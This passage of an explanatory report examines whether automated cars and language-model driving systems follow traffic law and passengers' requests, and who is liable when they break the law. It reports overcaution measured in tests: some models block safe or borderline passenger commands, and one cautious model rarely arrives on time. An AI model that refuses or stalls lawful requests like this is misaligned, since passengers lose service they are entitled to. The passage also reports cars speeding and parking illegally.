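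SafeDriveVLA is worse at following instructions about speed. It missed the requested speed by an average of 4.3 metres per second (nearly 10 mph), while the SimLingo versions missed by 1.3 to 1.7. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the increase in error over their basic model to the caution that the modes add. The prediction network is also given the manoeuvre the passenger requested but not the speed.

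Fifteen further tests used instructions that would be unacceptable anywhere or that gave the car false information. One was an order to accelerate through a red light, and another was a false claim that the car had the right of way. Adding these instructions to the same routes lowered SafeDriveVLA's driving score from 94.7 to 83.9 and SimLingo's from 95.7 to 76.0. These scores are averages over all 15 routes, so they do not show whether orders or false claims lowered the scores more.

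Caution can also make a driving model late, which refusal tests do not measure. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models driving simulated cars while passengers made and changed requests. When GPT-5.6-Sol was the only language model on the road, it had no collisions and scored 80.8 out of 100 for fulfilling requests, but it reached the destination in time on only 20% of trips. Its average speed across all tests was 11.4 km/h.

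### Screening the request before driving

Another option is to screen the words before they reach the part of the system that drives. In Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, this is the job of Jev, a model that gives probabilities for predefined answers instead of writing text. Jev estimates the probability that the passenger is explicitly asking the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law:

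- at 0.8 or above, the system refuses the request;
- from 0.2 up to 0.8, it holds the request and asks for clarification;
- below 0.2, it carries out the request, unless the words have nothing to do with driving.

Jev also estimates how aggressively the passenger wants the car to drive and which manoeuvre they want. The driving part never receives the text of a request refused at screening, so clever wording in that request cannot influence it.

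Qu and colleagues tested the screening on 138 commands in English and Chinese, including unsafe ones such as tailgating and running a red light. "Blocked" in the table means refused or held for clarification.

| Type of command | Jev | GPT-6-luna | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (23): blocked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Safe (105): blocked | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Borderline (10): refused | 0% | 37% | 20% | 0% |
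| Borderline (10): held for clarification | 30% | 40% | 33% | 10% |

Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands, including the three in Chinese, and no safe ones. This is the clearest measurement here of wrongly refused requests, but the test was small. Even if those 23 commands were a random sample of the unsafe requests passengers might make, the result would be consistent with Jev missing up to about 12% of them.

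The borderline commands have no agreed answer. One is to stay "glued to the bumper" of the car ahead so that nobody cuts in, and Jev held it for clarification. Asking "Do you mean a shorter gap that is still safe?" could turn this into a lawful request. In the driving tests, however, nobody answered, and the car did not act on held requests.

The system has a second stage because screening the passenger's words does not make the driving safe. Every half-second, the car can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A small language model predicts how the surrounding vehicles would move over the next two seconds after each of these actions. Ordinary code then works out whether the car would collide, how close it would come to other vehicles, and its final lane and speed. Jev receives these results as text and selects an action that suits the passenger. It is instructed to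 avoid dangerous actions if a safe one is available, and it followed this instruction in 98.7% of decisions in a simulated motorway merge. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction is not a hard filter, though one would be easy to add.

| Information given to Jev | Cars that collided, simulated merge | Cars that collided, replayed motorway traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene only | 26.0% | 48.2% |
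| Consequences predicted by the language model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Consequences if other cars keep their speed | 2.8% | 1.8% |

The improvement came from telling Jev the consequences, and a very simple prediction of them worked about as well as the trained model's. The trained model did better at following requests. In the merge, the car stopped in all 100 trials in which the passenger asked it to when Jev was given the trained model's predictions, compared with 90 when it was given the simple one, which often wrongly showed a car behind hitting it.

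Overall, the car did what the passenger intended in 93% of trials with 24 commands. The rate was 90% for reworded requests, 91% for requests in Chinese and 97.5% for requests phrased as negatives, such as "Don't drive too fast". Two unsafe commands counted as successes if the car refused them without a collision, which it did in 98.8% of trials.

Some successes would have happened without the instruction. When passengers asked to let a car merge in front, the car merged in 92.5% of trials, but it also merged in 75% of trials without the request. The difference of 17.5 percentage points is a better measure of the request's effect than the 92.5% success rate. *Language2Drive* uses pairs for the same reason.

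The two stages can miss violations of traffic law. The screening looks for an explicit request to break the law, and the predictions cover collisions but no traffic rules. "Turn left here" can therefore pass both stages even where a sign forbids the turn. Similarly, "I'm late for a meeting" raised the car's average speed in the merge from 19.2 to 26.7 metres per second (43 to 60 mph), and neither stage checks that speed against the limit. A runtime check on the planned path could catch such violations.

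### What simulation cannot show

None of these tests used a real car with a real passenger. Qu and colleagues gave their system the exact positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car must estimate from its sensors. They replayed recorded motorway traffic, but the other vehicles could react to the system's car only by braking or accelerating in their own lanes. The simulated collision rate of 2.4% in one kind of merge therefore cannot be converted into a rate per mile on public roads.

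The passengers were simulated too. Most of the instructions came from prepared lists, with no background noise, frightened passengers or second passenger who disagreed. Some people in the study by Stampf and colleagues bargained with a car that refused to speed, but the tests here do not show whether a model that refuses the first request gives in to the fourth. They also do not show how often real passengers make unlawful requests, which must be known to estimate how much harm a given refusal rate would prevent.

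They also focus more on danger than on law. Many of the unsafe instructions would cause a collision within seconds, and a model can learn to avoid collisions without learning any traffic rules. Driving at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone on an empty road is unlawful but may cause no collision in a thousand simulated runs. The closest test of such a case is the *Language2Drive* request to exceed a speed limit, which each model received once.

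A better test would pair a lawful request with an unlawful one in the same words. The passenger would say "turn left here" at two junctions that differ only in a no-left-turn sign, and the car would pass only if it turned at the junction without the sign and declined at the other. A car that always obeys or always refuses would score 50% on single requests but 0% on pairs.

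## Do automated cars on the road obey traffic law?

Automated cars on public roads have driven through 30 km/h zones at 44 km/h, received thousands of parking tickets and passed stopped school buses. The records are much better evidence of which rules the cars break than of how often they break them.

A violation can have three causes. The car may misread the scene. In a University of Queensland (2026) account of 100 days with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge and had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. The maker may also have chosen the behaviour, for instance by designing the car to keep up with speeding traffic, or the person on board may have selected it with a setting.

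The remedy for a violation depends on its cause. Better cameras won't slow down a car that reads the speed limit correctly but is designed to exceed it, and a runtime check won't help if it relies on the same misread sign as the policy.

Causes can also combine. In Europe, according to the Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, the driver can set the maximum speed to a fixed percentage above the limit that the car currently detects:

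maximum speed = detected limit × (1 + offset)

On a street with a legal limit of 30 km/h, this gives:

| Limit the car detects | Driver's offset | Maximum speed | Excess over the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0% | 30 km/h | 0 |
| 30 km/h | 10% | 33 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0% | 50 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h | 25 km/h |

In the last row, the driver asked for 10% over the limit and could end up 83% over it. Most of the excess comes from the misreading, but a police officer who measured the car's speed at 55 would not know that.

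### Speed profiles and "Mad Max"

American drivers used to have a similar setting. An older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a "Max Speed Offset", which let the driver set the maximum percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit if it needed to match the flow of traffic, while the software controlled how much of that allowance the car used.

Tesla removed that setting in version 14 of the software, released in October 2025. According to the release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects a speed profile instead of a precise offset, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. The descriptions of the five profiles below come from the current US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, and the last column also draws on other reports.

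| Profile | Tesla's description | Speed relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Below |
| Chill | Slower lanes, very few lane changes | Can go above |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic | Can go above |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes | About 10 mph above, in one reviewer's experience |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes | No figure given |

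The information on Chill and Standard comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026), and the information on Hurry comes from a reviewer at Teslarati. Besides the profile, the car sets its speed using posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. If those Teslas usually exceeded the limit on a road, their data could make the next car drive faster there too.

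It is hard to say whether a Tesla speeding in the Mad Max profile does so because of its driver or its maker. The driver has chosen to go faster, since new owners start in the Sloth profile and have to switch themselves. But Tesla's software picks the speed, and the driver can no longer set a numerical cap. No profile is described as driving at the speed limit, so someone who wants to do exactly 65 in a 65 mph zone has no profile for it.

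Most complaints about the change come from people who accept some speeding. A Tesla owner writing for Electrek (2026) thinks nobody wants a car that drives at exactly 50 in a 50 zone while everyone else drives at 60, but wants to decide how far over the limit the car goes.

Tesla has refused to bring the setting back. In an August 2026 post on X, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum speed control an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that does more harm than good. He added that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, quotes the post in *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* and expects the car to learn each time the driver presses the accelerator or slows it down. A driver who habitually speeds would then teach the car to speed, as could happen with the driver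 profiles in *Drive My Way*.

EVANNEX also suggests that dropping the offset helps Tesla with European regulators, who object to speeding. But InsideEVs reports that European Teslas have maximum speed and offset settings, while American ones have profiles such as Sloth and Mad Max. Removing the offset also wouldn't stop the speeding, because the American profiles can exceed the limit without it.

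### A Belgian test on low-speed streets

*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026) summarises the most detailed public test of FSD's compliance with speed limits. Over three days in July 2026, a small Brussels non-profit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists drove a Tesla Model 3 about 400 km, mostly on low-speed streets where people walk and cycle.

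Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) lists the test settings from the group's 36-page report. The car ran version 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode, with the speed offset at zero and a "contextual" maximum-speed setting switched off. The testers had not set the car to exceed the limit, so the likely causes of the speeding are the car's perception of the street and Tesla's design.

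| Type of street | Legal limit | Streets or segments tested | Car exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 30 km/h | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| Residential "home zones" | 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) |

The report's best-known figure, 44 km/h, is the car's average speed on the segments where it was speeding, according to the group's summary. Carscoops instead describes it as the average of the highest speeds on those segments, which would mean the car's typical speed there was lower. The group adds, citing the World Health Organization, that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. If Carscoops is right, that comparison applies only to the car's peak speeds on those segments.

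On roughly 90% of the segments, the screen showed the supervising driver a speed limit that was too high. In some cases it briefly displayed the 30 km/h sign and then went back to 50. The camera had evidently read the sign in those cases, so the mistake came later, perhaps when the software combined the sign with map data, and better cameras alone would not fix it.

The same figure also casts doubt on whether the car was obeying the limit on the segments where it did not speed. If the car showed the wrong limit on about 26 of the 29 segments and exceeded 30 km/h on only 16, it stayed below 30 on about 10 while displaying a higher limit. Traffic or a narrow street may have kept it slow. The group found higher speeds where traffic flowed freely, so a test at a quieter time of day might have found more speeding.

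On designated cycle streets in Belgium, drivers may not overtake cyclists or exceed 30 km/h. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a report's finding that a car using FSD did not show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. It seems to have treated these streets as ordinary roads, where passing a cyclist is normal.

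Landymore's headline is much harsher than the report. The group found that FSD was generally careful and courteous with pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. The Flemish government had formed a similar impression. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the mobility minister approved the system in June after Tesla completed 5,000 km of supervised testing. The minister's approval letter, quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*, describes the driving in tests as mostly defensive, cautious and anticipatory. These findings are compatible with the speeding in Brussels, since a car can give way to other road users and still drive too fast for the street.

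The group tested one car with one software version and chose the streets itself, so 55% is not FSD's speeding rate across Belgium. Even if the 29 segments were a random sample of Brussels' 30 km/h zones, the true share could plausibly be from about 38% to 72%. The test also didn't measure human drivers on the same streets at the same times, and many of them presumably speed there too. Even if they do, a car that shows its supervisor the wrong limit makes supervision harder.

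The group sent the report to the Dutch and Flemish authorities and asked them to reconsider their approvals. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, told Reuters that it would assess the findings in context. Tesla did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

Speeding had already troubled other regulators. According to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026), Swedish investigators were surprised that FSD routinely exceeds posted limits. At least some of this speeding is deliberate, unlike the wrong limits in Brussels, since Tesla has asked European authorities to let its cars exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic.

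### US federal investigations

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations by FSD. It began with 58 reports, including some of cars running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. Some drivers complained that the car had not displayed the correct state of the traffic light, which suggests it had misread the scene.

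Fifty-eight reports from 2.9 million cars don't give a violation rate. Not every owner uses FSD, a driver who brakes in time has little reason to file a complaint, and some drivers may not notice that they have broken a rule. NHTSA uses such reports to decide what to investigate. They can reveal a pattern, such as repeated failures at one junction, but not how common it is.

Federal regulators are also looking into Mad Max, one of the speed profiles in Tesla's FSD, according to the Larry's World column *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*. In mid-November 2026, Landymore still described Tesla as facing government investigations over FSD's safety.

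### Waymo's parking tickets

A Waymo robotaxi has no supervising driver and no equivalent of Tesla's "Mad Max" setting. Passengers can influence where it stops, but the car determines whether a particular spot along the kerb is suitable.

It often chooses badly. Between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco, according to city data that the local news site Gazetteer SF obtained. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, gives the yearly totals:

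| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 146 |

The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. A Waymo spokesperson told Gazetteer that the company pays through a city programme for fleets and is working on its parking.

About a quarter of the tickets, 2,038, were for stopping in spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others were for stopping in prohibited spaces, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) lists the places with the most tickets. Officers issued 577 at one address near Pier 39, 369 at another two blocks away and 288 on a short stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District. Those three places account for 15% of the total. Because so many tickets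 were issued in the same few places, Waymo's choice of pick-up points is a more likely cause than cars missing signs. Moving a few of those points might prevent hundreds of tickets.

Herger, who is sympathetic to robotaxis, objects that "illegal parking" is a misleading name for stopping to let someone in or out. San Francisco requires taxis to stop within 12 inches of the kerb and away from bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bike paths. Herger argues that, with nearly 500,000 vehicles registered in the city, a lawful space is often too far from the passenger to be useful. This is a fair point about the city's kerbs, but Waymo still chooses to break the law. It could make its passengers walk further, but has instead accepted fines of $115 a ticket, which it can treat as an operating expense.

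The number of tickets is hard to interpret without the number of trips. Herger puts Waymo's fleet at more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 4,000 nationwide, and a related post puts its national total at 4 million trips a month. If the Bay Area's share of trips matches its share of cars, Waymo makes about 1.2 million trips there each month. With about 640 tickets a month in 2026, that would be about one ticket for every 1,900 trips. The true rate in San Francisco is probably higher, because some of those trips took place elsewhere in the Bay Area and the fleet was presumably smaller earlier in the year. The growth of the service explains at least part of the increase in tickets since 2024.

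Austin's total is much smaller. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* counts 83 tickets worth $9,325 since Waymo launched there in 2024, based on city records that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Sixty-four were for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, perhaps because a few tickets listed two violations. The largest fine, $519, was for stopping in a space reserved for disabled drivers.

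San Francisco has issued Waymo a hundred times as many parking tickets as Austin has. Worse parking is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the totals also depend on the size of the fleet, the shortage of kerb space and the number of parking officers. The figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is no easier. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers also double-park, but an officer can tell them to move on, whereas an empty robotaxi stays put and gets a ticket. A proper comparison would count all illegal stops by both kinds of car at the same kerbs, ticketed or not.

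The tickets are also all for parking, so they can't show how often the cars run red lights, speed or fail to yield. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car commits a moving violation. Manufacturers must report each notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The number of notices is likely to rise at first regardless of how the cars drive, because police had no such procedure before.

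### School buses, closed ramps and a police patrol

Waymo's more serious violations are less common, and most seem to involve scenes the software misinterpreted. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, some after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December.

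The district had cameras on its buses, so this count depends less than most traffic statistics on whether a police officer was nearby. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus and waited. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and the same cameras could show how often they do it per encounter.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, about its whole US fleet, after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall covered every car with the faulty software, not only those that had entered a construction site. Unlike one human driver's misunderstanding of a closed ramp, a software fault can lead every car in a fleet to make the same mistake until the company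 changes the software.

Temporary closures are difficult for the same reason as Beijing's Olympic lanes. The rule is new and short-lived, and drivers may learn of it from cones or a police officer instead of a permanent sign. In November 2026, a video showed a Waymo car speeding past traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and coming close to a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was trying to break up the traffic. The robotaxi then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars and at one point switched on its turn signal. Maxwell notes that the Highway Patrol had not commented, so the video is the only evidence. The car may not have recognised what the patrol was doing, or it may have recognised the police cars but still planned to overtake them like any slow vehicle.

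Under rules that took effect in July 2026, the California DMV can restrict a fleet that behaves like this without waiting for a recall. It can limit the number of cars, the area they serve, their speed and the conditions in which they operate, whatever caused the violation.

### Violations and crashes

A car can break the law often and rarely crash, because most illegal parking hurts nobody and speeding on an empty street usually doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's own comparison, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million driverless miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. During part of the same period, San Francisco was ticketing the company dozens of times a week. Judging Waymo by its tickets alone would badly underrate its safety, but its low crash rate doesn't make it legal for its cars to block bike lanes.

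Tesla's crash record is harder to interpret. The Dutch road authority, RDW, announced in June 2026 that 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven 24 million km with FSD without a serious incident, according to Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026). By the statistical rule of three, no incidents in 24 million km is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 8 million km. Ordinary European drivers have fatal crashes much less often than that, so they would probably have had none over this distance either.

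Human drivers also supervised the system over these kilometres. When the tester in Brussels stopped the car from overtaking a cyclist, the group's report counted the attempt as a failure, but it would never appear in crash statistics. A supervised car's crash rate measures the system and its driver together. The rate can be very low because the driver keeps correcting the car, so it doesn't predict how the same software would perform with a passenger who cannot intervene.

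Comparisons with human drivers also have faults. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own figures with a US crash rate for all vehicles that included far less severe accidents. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Both differences make FSD look safer than a fair comparison would.

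RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a more closely matched comparison, between recent Teslas without FSD and test vehicles with FSD that had driven in Europe. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. This comparison removes the effect of the car's age, but if professional testers supervised the vehicles with FSD, the drivers still differed.

Tesla's later European studies separate motorways from city streets and compare FSD with manual driving, both with and without active safety features. The company acknowledges that the fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch FSD on for an easy, dry commute and take over in heavy rain, FSD will have fewer crashes even if it drives no better than they do.

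Crash records are least useful for rules that guard against rare but terrible events. A car that passes a stopped school bus will almost never hit a child, and 19 such passes in Austin would probably not measurably change a crash rate. For these rules, regulators need to count both the violations and the opportunities to commit them.

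## Who is responsible for a violation, and what the law lets a passenger decide

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, so when a driverless car runs a red light, the police have nobody to fine in the usual way. Governments have begun to write rules for driverless cars. Under all of them, the car should obey traffic law, but they differ on who may let it depart from a traffic rule and who is penalized for a violation. None of those in the table lets a passenger suspend a traffic rule.

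| Rules | Must the system obey traffic law? | Exceptions | What a person on board may command | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of June 2026 | Yes | Instructions from police and similar officials; others depend on national law | Handing over the driving to someone able to drive | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Depend on national law | A stop | Depends on national law |
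| Germany | Yes | A remote supervisor may approve a manoeuvre | No manoeuvre that breaks a rule | The supervisor, for breaching the supervisor's own duties; the vehicle's keeper pays for damage |
| Britain | Yes, with an "acceptably low" risk of violations | No list of permitted violations | Taking over, if the car has a user-in-charge | The company behind the system, or a licensed operator |
| California | Yes | Safety, in the rules before 2026 | Whatever the maker offers within the law | The maker, mainly through its permit |
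| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | The driver must | Those that apply to any driver | Everything, as the driver | The driver |

### From a UN vote to national law

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted for two matching texts on automated driving systems. Both cover systems that do all the driving, not driver assistance. UN Regulation 185 (document WP.29/2026/137) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (WP.29/2026/139) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, Canada and China, do not have to accept one another's approvals.

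Neither vote changed national law by itself. Under the treaty procedure for Regulation 185, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect sooner, in roughly a month.

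The agreement has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. A member can still opt out by giving notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation.

The global technical regulation has even less direct force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a signatory is expected to start the process of incorporating some or all of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, lists the United States, China and the EU among those that voted for the regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

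According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. American safety standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas the UN text relies on a broader safety argument. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. Comments are open until July 2027.

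### What the UN texts require

An automated driving system must comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. An authority or assessor reviews it. The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds, according to Sidley, so it does not specify how many red-light violations are too many.

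A separate document, still in draft, will help authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) puts its possible adoption in March 2027. Under one proposal for the draft, the car would need a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other "road safety agents", such as to pull over, move out of the way or not overtake. The strategy may involve remote staff or letting the officer drive. This is consistent with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which ranks an officer's directions above signs, lights and road markings.

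The car also must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, and this duty can conflict with strict obedience to traffic rules. Under a British proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, ordinary delays, such as slowing for a light or waiting at an unprotected turn, are acceptable. Waiting twenty minutes behind a double-parked truck is harder to defend as ordinary. Whether the car may cross a solid line to pass the truck still depends on the national traffic code.

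UN negotiators have discussed switching the system off as the main command for people on board. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have warned that the adopted text could be misread as requiring the car to start a handover whenever a user asks. Their autumn 2026 proposals, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have some systems start a handover only if the user is available to drive. The user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls, so a passenger in a car without a steering wheel would never qualify.

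During the handover, the system would keep the car under safe control and gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the person took over. It could increase them again if the person drove unsafely. If the person did not take over in time, the car would keep driving itself or stop, depending on who had started the handover. These proposals assume that someone who wants control will become the driver, so they do not cover a passenger who wants to stay in the back seat and have the car run a red light.

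### Stopping and restarting under EU rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives passengers little control beyond asking the car to stop. Under its original wording, occupants must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop, and to get out once it is stationary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, so the current wording may differ.

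Stopping the car does not give the passenger the right to restart it. An automated car enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state, when it cannot or should not continue. *Automated vehicles* (2026) compares the requirements for leaving that state. The car may set off again only when its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system first.

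The stricter rule makes more sense when a passenger asked for the stop. A car that stopped because of a faulty sensor can test the sensor. But if a passenger stopped it to get away from someone violent, a self-check could find nothing wrong because the car can't test for that danger.

### Germany's remote supervisor

German law has a procedure for a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. According to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, the Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, allows driverless cars in defined areas but requires a natural person to act as technical supervisor. The supervisor does not steer the car, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the law's principles.

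If a robotaxi comes up behind a double-parked truck on a German street and cannot legally pass it because of a solid centre line, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires the car to bring itself to a minimal risk state (Library of Congress, 2021). The car then suggests possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to assess them.

Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess the suggestion and approve it if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The car must refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and must stay in, or return to, a minimal risk state. Tener and Lanir proposed much the same division of authority for remote operators.

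The passenger does not decide whether the manoeuvre is approved. The supervisor must contact the people on board when the car has put itself in a minimal risk state, so a passenger can report that the truck driver has just come back. Approval depends on whether the manoeuvre is safe, so a passenger being late for a flight is not a reason to grant it.

This arrangement is slow by design. It works when a lane is blocked and the car can wait for an answer, but not when a pedestrian steps out a second before impact. For such emergencies, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system, which must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

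Bird & Bird's *Germany* describes the technical supervisor as a new bearer of certain legal duties, such as switching the system off when necessary. The supervisor can be at fault for neglecting these duties, but is not the driver and is not responsible for every decision the software makes. If the car causes damage, its keeper, normally the company that runs it, is liable regardless of fault, as the keeper of an ordinary German car is.

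### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel "safely" and "legally" without anyone monitoring it. The act defines "legally" as with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This is more realistic than requiring perfect obedience, but someone has to decide what risk is acceptable. The act also requires a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

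An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure the car continues to meet this test. If the car stops meeting it, the government can order the company to fix the problem or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

Some cars will still need a person who can take over. The act calls this person the user-in-charge, who is in a position to control the car but is not doing so while it drives itself. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. A user-in-charge who takes control is again liable as the driver. The user-in-charge remains responsible throughout for duties other than driving, such as having insurance.

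The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission developed this role over more than three years and recommended it in a joint report in January 2022. They reasoned that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and that it would be unfair to prosecute someone for not paying attention after telling them they did not have to. Responsibility returns to the person when they receive a clear request to take over, with enough time to respond.

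They also preferred regulatory penalties to criminal prosecution for most failures by the companies, hoping that firms would then report mistakes and learn from them. But a regulator with too few staff or too little data may penalise nobody.

The commissions considered writing exceptions to traffic rules, and in 2018 they asked the public whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. The act contains no list of such exceptions, so whether a car may do these things depends mostly on the general test and existing traffic law.

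In a car designed to travel without a user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. Passengers therefore have no driving duties and no right to take over. Most of this scheme has yet to start. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

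### California's notices

Assembly Bill 1777 created the notices of noncompliance that California police can now issue for driverless cars. They are not ordinary traffic tickets. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice must state the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate.

The manufacturer has to report the notice to the DMV. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened. The notice also carries no fine, so the headline *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* could give the wrong impression.

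Waymo pays about $115 for each ticket when its cars park illegally in San Francisco, but when one runs a red light, the company receives a notice that it only has to report. The DMV's new power to restrict a fleet is a much greater threat than a fine to a company that depends on its permit, provided the DMV is willing to use that power.

The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires a permit for deployment, and its requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants also cover commercial services. Before this revision, a manufacturer had to certify that its cars were designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local rules except when breaking them was necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. That exception was wider than the one D'Amato and colleagues propose because it did not require an imminent collision, but it did not allow a car to break a rule just to save time.

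Laws written for human drivers can fit robotaxis badly. California's 2012 law on automated vehicles, for example, defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Read literally, this might include a passenger who taps "start ride". Assembly Bill 1777 avoids the problem for moving violations by directing enforcement at the manufacturer.

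Since July 2026, the same law has let emergency officials send a manufacturer a message marking out an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, according to CalMatters. In a wildfire, this would keep empty cars out of the way of fire engines, but it could also turn away a car that someone inside the area had ordered so they could escape. The law leaves this choice to the officials, who can see more of the emergency than one passenger can but may not know about that passenger.

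### Driver assistance and the Colorado ticket

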